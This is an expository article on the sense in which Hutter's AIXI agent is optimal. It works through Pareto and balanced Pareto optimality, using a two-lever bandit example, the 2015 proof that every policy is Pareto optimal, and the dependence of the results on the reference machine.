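# In what sense is AIXI optimal? The claims, their refutations and what remains

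## AIXI and the terms in which its optimality is stated

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act in an unknown environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in an April 2000 technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It is a model of reinforcement learning, the part of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its one assumption about the environment is that a computer program could generate it, if necessary with random coin flips. The agent gives some credence to every such environment, usually more to those with short programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under these combined beliefs. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the combined beliefs.

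No computer can carry out the calculation, so AIXI is an ideal and not a usable algorithm. It is of interest because of the claim that it behaves in the best way possible for an agent that starts out ignorant. Between 2000 and 2005 Hutter proved or conjectured several versions of that claim. Between 2010 and 2015 other researchers, and eventually Hutter himself, showed that most of them are trivial, depend on an arbitrary choice, or fail. The dispute is about what "best" means. The definitions needed to follow it are given below and come largely from Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), written under Hutter's supervision.

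### Agent, environment and history

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The history before step $t$ is the full record of what has happened:

$$h_{<t}=a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}.$$

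A policy $\pi$ maps each history to a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$. If it always puts probability 1 on a single action, the policy is deterministic. An environment $\nu$ does the corresponding job on the other side of the loop: it gives the probability $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of the next percept from the history and the latest action. Together a policy and an environment fix the probability of every history, which is the product of all the single steps:

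$$\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

Most work in reinforcement learning makes assumptions about the environment that the theory of AIXI does not. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and researchers often also assume that the agent can always return to an earlier situation. In the theory of AIXI, the percept at step one million may depend on the first action, and an early mistake may be irreversible.

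One restriction remains: the agent stands outside the environment and affects it only through actions. Leike remarks that this assumption fits a chess program better than it fits a robot whose computer is part of the world it acts in.

### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

An agent that acts forever can collect an infinite sum of rewards, and infinite sums are hard to compare. A discount function avoids the problem. It attaches a weight $\gamma_t\ge 0$ to the reward of each step, such that all the weights have a finite sum. The weight that remains from step $t$ onwards is $\Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is then

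$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\sum_{k\ge t}\frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_k\mid h_{<t},\,\pi,\,\nu\big],$$

in words, the average reward that the agent can expect from now on, with each future step counted at its discount weight. A value of 1 means full reward forever, a value of 0 means none. The division by $\Gamma_t$ does not change which policy is best, but it matters for everything that concerns the long run. In 2002 Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, pointed out that without it all values would go to zero with time, in every environment and for every policy. Any two policies would then look equally good in the end, for no better reason than that the weights had run out.

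The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value is then the expectation of $(1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$. Each reward is weighted $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it.

How far ahead must such an agent look? The effective horizon answers this. It is the smallest number of steps after which no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight is left:

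$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\{k:\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon\}.$$

An agent that plans only as far as the effective horizon misjudges the value of a policy by at most $\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting this horizon is $\lceil\log_\gamma\varepsilon\rceil$, which does not depend on $t$. With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, the next 22 steps carry 90 per cent of the weight at any time step.

Other discount functions make the agent more patient with age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, used $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, for which $\Gamma_t=1/t$. The agent must then look $9t$ steps ahead to cover 90 per cent of the weight, which is 900 steps at step 100 and 9,000 at step 1,000. They thought it reasonable to allow a growing horizon, since people also tend to become less short-sighted as they age. Several of the results on AIXI hold for one kind of horizon and fail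 for the other.

The optimal value $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy can reach in $\nu$ after that history. A policy that attains it after every history is $\nu$-optimal. Under the assumptions made so far (finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards, a finite sum of weights), each environment $\nu$ has at least one deterministic $\nu$-optimal policy.

### The universal prior, the mixture and AIXI

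The agent does not know its true environment, $\mu$, but the theory assumes that $\mu$ belongs to a set of candidates called the environment class $\mathcal{M}$. This assumption is weaker for a larger class, and AIXI's class is about as large as a theory of computation allows. It contains all lower semicomputable environments, which include every computable one. An environment is lower semicomputable if a program can produce better and better lower bounds on its probabilities, though there may be no way to compute how close the bounds are. The probabilities of the next percept may also add up to less than 1. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe allowing such sums as mainly a technical trick on which no interpretation depends.

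A universal prior assigns a weight $w_\nu>0$ to every environment in this class, with a total of at most 1. The usual choice is

$$w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$ on a fixed reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run every program. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's receives about a thousandth of its weight. Hutter justifies the choice by Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple hypotheses, and the prior extends to acting agents a method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences.

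Averaging all the environments with these weights yields the mixture

$$\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t}).$$

Here $\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_{<t}$ when the agent takes the actions $a_{<t}$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which $\nu$ assigns no probability. The mixture $\xi$ behaves like an environment, so policies have values in it, and some policy is optimal in it. A $\xi$-optimal policy is Bayes-optimal, and AIXI is a Bayes-optimal policy for a universal prior.

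Written out for an agent that lives for $m$ steps and does not discount, the rule for its next action is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}a_{t:m}).$$

The formula is calculated backwards from the last step to the present. Each step involves finding the best action in every situation that could arise, then averaging over the percepts that could lead there. The formula contains no separate instruction to explore. If an experiment now would bring enough reward later, the nested maxima already include that gain.

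The definition does not single out one policy. Two actions may tie, and either is then acceptable. More seriously, the weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, held that this choice affects AIXI only slightly, and treated the agent as unique apart from the horizon and unimportant details. For Solomonoff's method of prediction, there is good reason not to worry about the choice, since changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant.

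### Why "optimal" needs a definition

The $\mu$-optimal policy, which Hutter calls AIμ, has the highest value in the true environment $\mu$ by construction. Leike and Hutter put $\mu$-optimality at the top of their list of optimality notions, with the objection that it requires knowing $\mu$ in advance. An agent that doesn't yet know its environment must spend some of its time exploring.

Without that knowledge, one can only compare policies across the whole class $\mathcal{M}$. A policy that achieves a higher value than another in some environments usually achieves a lower value in others. Leike defines the agent's task as maximising expected reward in any environment in the class. He calls this deliberately vague, because it does not specify how much reward in one environment makes up for a loss in another.

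Hutter's 2003 overview contains a short proof that there need not be a policy that is best, or even nearly best, in every environment. The proof uses two environments and two actions. In each environment, the first action determines all later reward, with one choice bringing reward 1 forever and the other bringing reward 0 forever. The environments differ only in which action does which. Whatever a policy does first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of them. Intelligence does not help, because the agent must choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in.

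Each notion of optimality is therefore a rule for comparing rows. Pareto optimality compares them entry by entry. Balanced Pareto optimality compares the sums of their entries, weighted by the prior. Self-optimization and asymptotic optimality require the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value to close in the long run, however large it is at the beginning.

### The linearity of value

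One fact connects the mixture to the environments inside it, and most of the proofs in this field use it. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the environments:

$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

where a value without a history is the value at the start. The proof is short. For a fixed policy, the probability of a history under $\xi$ is the weighted sum of its probabilities under the environments $\nu$, because the policy's own factors $\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})$ are the same in all of them and come out of the sum. Value is an expected reward, and the expectation under a weighted sum of distributions is the weighted sum of the expectations.

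Later in the agent's life the same equation holds with updated weights,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})=\sum_\nu V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})\;w(\nu\mid h_{<t}),\qquad w(\nu\mid h_{<t})=w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

AIXI learns only by using Bayes' rule to update the weight it gives each environment. An environment gains weight when it assigned the observed percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it assigned them a lower one.

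The optimal values satisfy only an inequality, $V_\xi^*\le\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^*$, because the left side uses a single policy in every environment, while the right side uses the optimal policy for each one. The difference between the two sides is the value an agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in.

### The two-lever example

A small example will test each notion of optimality in turn. The agent has two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives either always 1 or always 0, and the agent does not know which. The class of environments therefore has two members, "B good" and "B bad". The agent observes only its reward, which depends only on the lever just pulled, so this is a deterministic multi-armed bandit. Discounting is geometric with $\gamma=0.9$, so the first reward has a weight of 0.1 and all later rewards together have a weight of 0.9.

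Three policies matter, with these values at the start:

| Policy | Value if B is good | Value if B is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try B once, then keep the better lever | 1 | 0.45 |
| Always pull B | 1 | 0 |

The entry 0.45 comes from one step without reward followed by 0.5 forever, which gives $0.1\cdot 0+0.9\cdot 0.5$. The optimal value is 1 if B is good and 0.5 if B is bad, and no policy reaches both. The agent must pull B at the first step to get 1, but if B is bad, that pull leaves it 0.05 below the optimal value.

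Now let $p$ be the prior weight of "B good". By linearity the policy that tries B once has the mixture value $p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot\gamma/2$, while always pulling A has the mixture value $1/2$. Trying B is better when

$$p+(1-p)\frac{\gamma}{2}>\frac12\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)>\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ the threshold is $0.1/1.1$, about 0.091. The agent cannot do better by delaying its first try of B. A policy that pulls A for $n$ steps and then tries B has a mixture value of $(1-\gamma^n)\cdot\frac12$ plus $\gamma^n$ times the value of trying B at once. This is a weighted average of the values of the two options already compared, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. Pulling B reveals which environment the agent is in, and therefore which lever is better. So the Bayes-optimal agent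 tries B immediately if $p$ is above the threshold and never tries it if $p$ is below. At the threshold the two options tie.

With $p=0.2$ the trial has a mixture value of 0.56, against 0.5 for staying with A. An agent informed in advance would average $0.2\cdot 1+0.8\cdot 0.5=0.6$, so the agent loses 0.04 by not knowing. With $p=0.05$ the mixture value of the trial is only 0.4775, so the agent stays with A. The threshold for $p$ is lower for more patient agents. It is one third for $\gamma=0.5$ and about 0.0099 for $\gamma=0.99$, and it stays above zero whenever $\gamma$ is less than 1.

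The agent with $p=0.05$ pulls lever A, which gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, so it learns nothing about B and its weights stay at 0.05 and 0.95. It therefore makes the same choice at every later step. If B is good, the agent receives 0.5 at every step when it could receive 1. Its forecasts are still correct, since it expects 0.5 and gets 0.5. Leike proves more generally that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows becomes correct in the long run, but there is no comparable guarantee for actions it does not take. Whether such an agent counts as optimal depends on the notion of optimality used.

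The example is a limited stand-in for AIXI because AIXI's class contains these two environments and infinitely many others, including one in which B gives no reward for the first ten pulls and a reward of 1 for each pull after that. Some results for the full class differ from those for the two-lever example.

### From the first claims to the refutations

In his 2000 report, Hutter claimed to have strong arguments that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but he admitted difficulty in rigorously proving in what sense it was optimal. He proved the first theorems in his 2002 paper, showing that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in any countable class of environments and self-optimizing in every class that allows a self-optimizing policy.

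In the 2003 overview, Hutter labelled his central statement, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", a claim rather than a theorem, and he presented much of what follows it as an attempt to make it precise. He conceded that no universal agent can be self-optimizing in general. He still claimed that AIXI would learn to choose well in the long run in every relevant environment, with the reservation that strange environments might spoil the result. In his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), he turned this into a definite conjecture. As Lattimore and Hutter report it, the conjecture was that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments, which means that the gap between its value and the optimal value, averaged over time, goes to zero.

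Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, by showing that AIXI at some point stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising because Bayesian agents are commonly thought to balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. In 2011 they studied agents of any kind in the class of deterministic computable environments. They showed that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if the discount function is computable. Weakly asymptotically optimal policies exist under geometric discounting, but they are not computable, and for some discount functions with a growing horizon no such policies exist.

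The Pareto results remained, since Orseau's argument does not apply to them. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments, and that balanced Pareto optimality depends on the choice of reference machine, which Hutter had earlier thought nearly harmless. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that it has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine.

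## Pareto optimality and why every policy has it

Hutter pointed out in 2003 that any policy that starts from a better guess than the mixture does better than AIXI in the true environment, but probably worse in others. He therefore wanted a comparison that does not depend on which environment is the true one. If one policy does at least as well as another in every environment in the class, and better in at least one, there is no reason to prefer the other.

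A policy $\tilde\pi$ *dominates* a policy $\pi$ in the class $\mathcal{M}$ if

$$V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\ge V_\nu^{\pi}\ \text{ for all }\nu\in\mathcal{M}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_\rho^{\tilde\pi}>V_\rho^{\pi}\ \text{ for at least one }\rho\in\mathcal{M}.$$

A policy is Pareto optimal in $\mathcal{M}$ if no policy dominates it when their values are compared at the start. The term comes from economics, where a distribution of goods is Pareto optimal if no change would benefit one person without harming another. Here, environments take the place of people. The definition depends only on how two policies' values rank in each environment, not on the size of the difference, the number of environments in which it occurs, or their prior weight.

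### Hutter's proof for Bayes-optimal policies

Hutter's 2002 proof that a Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ is Pareto optimal requires a prior that gives each environment a positive weight. It is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that some policy $\pi$ dominates $\pi^*_\xi$. Then

$$V_\xi^{\pi}=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}\;>\;\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi^*_\xi}=V_\xi^{\pi^*_\xi}=V_\xi^*\;\ge\;V_\xi^{\pi}.$$

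The first equality holds because value is linear. The strict inequality follows from dominance. No term in the left-hand sum is smaller than the corresponding term on the right, and at least one is larger, because the environment in which $\pi$ does better has a positive weight. By linearity, the second sum equals the value of $\pi^*_\xi$ in the mixture. This value equals $V_\xi^*$ and is at least as high as $V_\xi^\pi$, because $\pi^*_\xi$ by definition maximises value in the mixture. The chain starts and ends with the same number but contains a strict inequality, which is impossible.

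If some weights are zero, a policy can maximize the mixture value and still be dominated. In the two-lever example, an agent with $p=1$ is certain that B is good, so always pulling B has the highest possible mixture value, 1. Trying B once and then keeping the better lever also gives 1 if B is good, but it gives 0.45 instead of 0 if B is bad, so it dominates always pulling B. Both policies have the same mixture value because the agent assigns probability 0 to getting a reward of 0 from B, and what it would do after that reward doesn't affect its expected reward.

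This first theorem concerns total reward over a fixed lifetime. A second theorem in the same paper covers discounted reward. Under it, after any history of any length, no policy does at least as well as $\pi^*_\xi$ from then on in every environment and better in at least one. The proof is the same, with the updated weights $w(\nu\mid h_{<t})$ in place of $w_\nu$. The comparison has to leave out environments that the history has ruled out, because they have weight zero and no well-defined value after it.

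Hutter's second theorem is stronger than the first. For example, a policy might always pull A, and be set to keep pulling A even if it had pulled B and received 1. That plan is bad, since B would then be certain to be the better lever. But the policy never pulls B, so the plan doesn't affect its value at the start, and no policy in the two-lever class dominates it there. The second theorem rules out such plans for AIXI.

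In the 2002 paper, Hutter described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and he went on to look for more demanding conditions. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, he called it "sort of a minimal demand" and held that a prediction scheme without it cannot count as optimal in any reasonable sense. He also took the result there to emphasize what is distinctive about predictors that use a Bayes mixture. Pareto optimality can be a minimal demand even if every policy meets it, but it can be distinctive only if some policies lack it.

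### A class in which the notion excludes policies

The two-lever class has such policies. As the case of $p=1$ showed, trying B once dominates always pulling B. But neither trying B once nor always pulling A dominates the other, because the trial loses 0.05 if B is bad and gains 0.5 if B is good. Pareto optimality therefore does not determine whether the agent should try B, which depends on $p$.

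One can work out exactly which policies are Pareto optimal in this class. Write $x$ for a policy's value if B is good and $y$ for its value if B is bad. At the threshold $p=1/11$ the agent is indifferent between trying B and staying with A, and no policy has a mixture value above 0.5. Every policy therefore satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{11}x+\tfrac{10}{11}y\le\tfrac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x+10y\le 5.5.$$

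A policy that reaches 5.5 is Bayes-optimal for a prior with positive weights on both environments, so it is Pareto optimal by Hutter's theorem. If a policy falls short of 5.5, another policy dominates it. A policy reaches 5.5 if it never pulls B, or if it keeps the better lever after first pulling B, whether that first pull comes at step one or step fifty. Always pulling A gives $0.5+5=5.5$, trying B at step one and then keeping the better lever gives $1+4.5=5.5$, and always pulling B gives 1.

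So in this class Pareto optimality is a modest requirement. It excludes the policies that ignore what a pull of B has revealed.

### The theorem that every policy is Pareto optimal

In AIXI's much larger class of environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI's class and for every class that includes it. Given any policy and another that supposedly dominates it, they construct an environment in which the second policy does worse than the first.

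Let $\pi$ be any deterministic policy, and suppose that a deterministic policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates it. Their values differ in at least one environment, so they cannot always behave alike. There must be a history that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions, at a time when some discount weight is still left. Let $h'$ be the shortest such history, with any tie settled by alphabetical order. It covers the steps before some step $k$ and contains the percepts $e'_1,\dots,e'_{k-1}$. Now define an environment $\beta$ as follows:

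- Before step $k$, it returns the percepts $e'_1,\dots,e'_{k-1}$ in order, whatever the agent does.
- If the action at step $k$ is $\pi(h')$, it pays 1 at that step and at every later step.
- If the action at step $k$ is anything else, it pays 0 at that step and at every later step.

Leike and Hutter call environments of this kind "buddy environments", because they reward $\pi$ and punish its rivals.

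In $\beta$ both policies receive the same percepts up to step $k$. They respond with the same actions, since $h'$ is a history that both can produce, and so they collect the same early rewards $r'_1,\dots,r'_{k-1}$. At step $k$ they part. From then on $\pi$ gets full reward and $\tilde\pi$ gets none:

$$V_\beta^{\pi}-V_\beta^{\tilde\pi}=\frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\Big(\sum_{t<k}\gamma_t r'_t+\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma_t\Big)-\frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\sum_{t<k}\gamma_t r'_t=\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0.$$

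(The paper's display gives the difference as $\Gamma_k$, omitting the division by $\Gamma_1$ that its own definition of value requires. This does not affect the sign.) The environment $\beta$ belongs to the class, and $\tilde\pi$ has a lower value than $\pi$ in $\beta$, so $\tilde\pi$ does not dominate $\pi$. The same argument works for any policy $\pi$ and any rival $\tilde\pi$, so every policy is Pareto optimal.

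Under geometric discounting the gap in value is $\gamma^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the first step at which the two policies differ. With $\gamma=0.9$, policies that first differ at the second step have a gap of 0.9 in the constructed environment. If they first differ at step 101, the gap is less than 0.00003, which is still enough to prevent dominance.

### The construction applied to the levers

In the two-lever class, the policy of trying B once dominates the policy of always pulling B. Both pull B at step 1 and keep pulling it if the reward is 1. After the history "B, reward 0", the first policy switches to A at step 2, while the second pulls B again.

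The constructed environment therefore pays 0 at the first step. From the second step on, it pays 1 if the agent pulls B at that step and 0 if the agent pulls A. Always pulling B gets $0.1\cdot 0+0.9\cdot 1=0.9$, while its rival gets 0. The difference matches the formula's $\Gamma_2/\Gamma_1=0.9$, so the rival does not dominate the policy of always pulling B.

This one addition doesn't yet make the policy of always pulling B Pareto optimal. Another policy can pull B twice and switch to A only if both pulls paid 0:

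| Policy | B good | B bad | Added environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Try B once, then keep the better lever | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Try B up to twice, then keep the better lever | 1 | 0.405 | 0.9 |
| Always pull B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The third row is at least as high as the fourth in every column and higher under "B bad", so in the class of three environments a policy that tries B twice dominates always pulling B. Adding an environment that gives 0 reward for two steps and then rewards a third pull of B prevents this, but then a policy that tries B three times dominates always pulling B. After any finite number of these additions, a policy that tries B more times still dominates. AIXI's class contains all of the infinitely many environments of this kind. To match always pulling B in each of them, a policy must also keep pulling B after any number of zeros, so it also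 gets 0 if B is bad.

The rewards of 0 for the rival policy matter as much as the rewards of 1 for the favoured one, because they leave the rival nothing better to switch to. Suppose instead that B gives 1 only from the eleventh pull onwards and A still gives 0.5. Always pulling B then has a value of only $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, because the first ten pulls give no reward, while trying B once and switching to A has a value of 0.45.

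### What the construction needs

The environment $\beta$ is computable even if $\pi$, like AIXI, is not, because $\beta$ needs only the action that $\pi$ takes after one history. A program for $\beta$ can store the percepts $e'_1,\dots,e'_{k-1}$ and the action $\pi(h')$ in a finite table. Such a program exists even if there is no way to find out which action belongs in the table, and membership in the class requires only that it exists. An environment that rewarded agreement with $\pi$ at every step would need a program that computes $\pi$.

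Leike and Hutter note that $\beta$ is a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, which means that it has finitely many hidden states and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. It can be built with one state for each of the steps 1 to $k$, plus a final state that gives reward 1 forever and another that gives reward 0 forever. The environment for the levers has four states. Pareto optimality is therefore already trivial in the class of all such finite-state environments, which is far smaller than AIXI's.

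Restricting the class to environments in which the agent can recover from mistakes would exclude $\beta$, whose final states cannot be left, but the proof does not need those states to be permanent. An environment can instead give $\pi$ reward 1 and its rival reward 0 for only seven steps after the two policies diverge, with arbitrary rewards afterwards. With $\gamma=0.9$, these steps carry $1-0.9^7$, or about 52 per cent, of the weight remaining at step $k$, so $\pi$ stays slightly ahead even if it gets nothing afterwards and its rival gets full reward. A class can therefore allow recovery from every mistake and still contain enough environments of this kind to make every policy Pareto optimal.

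The size of AIXI's environment class, otherwise its main attraction, is a drawback here because it makes every policy Pareto optimal. For every finite history and every action that might follow it, the class contains an environment in which only that action leads to reward.

### Policies that randomise

Leike and Hutter's proof is for deterministic policies. In his thesis Leike extended it to stochastic ones, and he replaced AIXI's class with the smaller class of computable environments whose percept probabilities always add up to 1. Two stochastic policies part at a history $h'$ when they give the next action different probabilities. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, there is at least one action $\alpha$ that $\pi$ takes with a higher probability than $\tilde\pi$ does. The constructed environment rewards $\alpha$ and punishes every other action. With $q$ for the probability of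 reaching $h'$ in this environment, which is the same for both policies, the difference in value is

$$\big(\pi(\alpha\mid h')-\tilde\pi(\alpha\mid h')\big)\;q\;\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0.$$

Suppose a policy pulls B first and, if B pays 0, tosses a fair coin at every later step to choose a lever. In an environment that then rewards B, this policy does better than a rival that switches to A for good, by $0.5\cdot 1\cdot 0.9=0.45$.

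The definition in Leike's thesis needs a small correction for this formula to hold. In that definition, the environment replays the percepts in $h'$ whatever the agent does before step $k$. Two deterministic policies still reach step $k$ with the same history, but stochastic policies can reach it after actions other than those in $h'$. They may then take $\alpha$ with different probabilities, and the formula omits these cases. It becomes correct if the environment also gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from the actions in $h'$. The policies have the same action probabilities up to $h'$, so this change affects their values equally and leaves only the difference at $h'$.

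### Admissibility in statistics

Pareto optimality has the same form as admissibility in statistical decision theory. A decision rule turns data into a decision, such as an estimate of an unknown quantity. Its risk is its expected loss, which depends on the true quantity. A rule is admissible if no other rule has lower risk for some possible quantities without having higher risk for others. Admissibility becomes Pareto optimality when environments replace the unknown quantity, policies replace decision rules, and negative value replaces risk. Hutter mentioned this relation in his paper on prediction and noted that statistics has results similar to his own.

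In statistics, Pareto optimality can rule out methods that seem faultless. Suppose that someone measures three or more unrelated quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same known size, and wants a low total squared error. The obvious method is to use each measurement as the estimate of its quantity. Charles Stein discovered in 1955 that this method is inadmissible, because a rule that pulls all the measurements towards a common point by a suitable amount has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true quantities are.

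Stein's result is possible because the statistician's alternatives have so much in common. The true quantities differ, but in every alternative the loss is squared error and the measurements scatter around the truth, so an estimate is never penalized for being accurate. The environments in AIXI's class share no such structure, because each one determines the reward as well as the observations, and a computable environment can attach any reward to any action.

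Even in statistics, admissibility is only a weak reason to use a rule. A rule that ignores the data and always estimates a normal mean as 5 is admissible under squared error. It has no error if the true mean is 5, and no rule that uses the data can equal it in that case. That one case is enough to prevent any other rule from dominating it, much as the constructed environments prevent a policy from being dominated.

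Statisticians also know a converse to the statement that Bayesian rules are admissible. Under mild conditions, every admissible rule is the best one for some prior or a limit of such rules. Hutter thought it would be interesting to know when the same holds for his mixtures. It holds in the two-lever class, because always pulling A and the immediate trial are each Bayes-optimal on one side of the threshold for $p$, and the delayed trials are Bayes-optimal exactly at it. In AIXI's class, where every policy is Pareto optimal, the converse would require a suitable prior for every policy, including always pulling B.

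### No dominance does not mean equal worth

Hutter's 2002 theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true, and he was right to call Pareto optimality a necessary condition. But the theorem is no longer evidence in AIXI's favour, because every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments, including one that repeats a single action forever and one that minimises expected reward. The property had seemed to come from maximising value in a mixture. Leike and Hutter conclude that Pareto optimality is not a useful criterion in this class.

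Pareto optimality does not make all these policies equally good. The 2015 theorem shows only that in AIXI's class no policy dominates another. A policy can be far better than another in almost every environment and still not dominate it, because it is slightly worse in a single contrived one. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.3 to "B good", 0.69 to "B bad" and 0.01 to the environment added above. It expects a value of about 0.61 from trying B once and about 0.31 from always pulling B, although neither policy dominates the other in these three environments.

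Hutter remarked in the paper on prediction that every algorithm for search and optimisation is Pareto optimal. He was referring to the "no free lunch" theorems, by which all search algorithms perform equally well on an unweighted average over all possible problems. Equal averages rule out dominance, because a dominating algorithm would have the higher average. The absence of dominance does not imply equal averages, however, and the proof for AIXI's class contains no averages. To rank policies there, one has to decide how to weigh a gain in one environment against a loss in another. Balanced Pareto optimality, the more demanding notion that Hutter introduced in the same 2002 paper, takes these weights from the prior.

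## Balanced Pareto optimality and its dependence on the prior

Hutter introduced balanced Pareto optimality because a designer may want a large gain in many environments even at the price of a small loss in a few. The condition adds up the gains and losses, each multiplied by the prior weight of the environment in which it occurs. A policy $\pi$ is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every policy $\tilde\pi$,

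$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu\big(V_\nu^{\pi}-V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\big)\ge 0.$$

No switch to another policy then brings a net gain under the prior.

### Hutter's theorem and its bound on trade-offs

Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ meets this condition in any countable class. Because value is linear,

$$\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\big(V_\nu^{\pi^*_\xi}-V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\big)=V_\xi^{\pi^*_\xi}-V_\xi^{\tilde\pi}\ge 0,$$

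and the inequality holds because $\pi^*_\xi$ maximises value in the mixture.

The theorem limits how much a rival policy can gain. Suppose that $\tilde\pi$ does worse than $\pi^*_\xi$ in a single environment $\lambda$, by an amount $\delta$, and better in an environment $\eta$, by an amount $g$. The weighted gain cannot exceed the weighted loss, so $w_\eta\, g\le w_\lambda\,\delta$, and therefore

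$$g\le\frac{w_\lambda}{w_\eta}\,\delta.$$

If the rival loses in several environments, its total weighted loss limits its total weighted gain in the same way.

With the usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, the ratio is $2^{K(\eta)-K(\lambda)}$. If $\eta$ is ten bits simpler than $\lambda$, the rival gains at most about a thousandth of what it loses. If $\eta$ is twenty bits more complex, the bound allows a gain of about a million times the loss. Since no value exceeds 1, the bound then rules out any gain only if the loss is below about a millionth. Hutter's theorem therefore mainly limits how much a rival can gain over AIXI in environments with short programs, and the reference machine determines which environments those are.

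### The Legg–Hutter intelligence score

The equation in Hutter's proof holds for any two policies, so a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when no other policy has a higher initial value in the mixture. AIXI meets this condition by definition. For a given prior, the condition usually excludes many policies, but plain Pareto optimality does not in AIXI's class of environments.

Shane Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed nearly the same quantity as a measure of intelligence. They began with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn it into a number, they multiplied an agent's value in each environment by a weight and added up the results:

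$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi.$$

Legg and Hutter defined their measure over computable environments only, and they bounded the total reward by 1 instead of discounting. Leike and Hutter apply the measure to AIXI's class of environments and use discounted value, so an agent's score is $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=V_\xi^\pi$. The policies with the highest score are then exactly the balanced Pareto optimal ones.

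Legg and Hutter avoided geometric discounting because its rate is a free parameter, and they wanted a single definition of intelligence. But their formula still has a free parameter, the reference machine used to define $K$.

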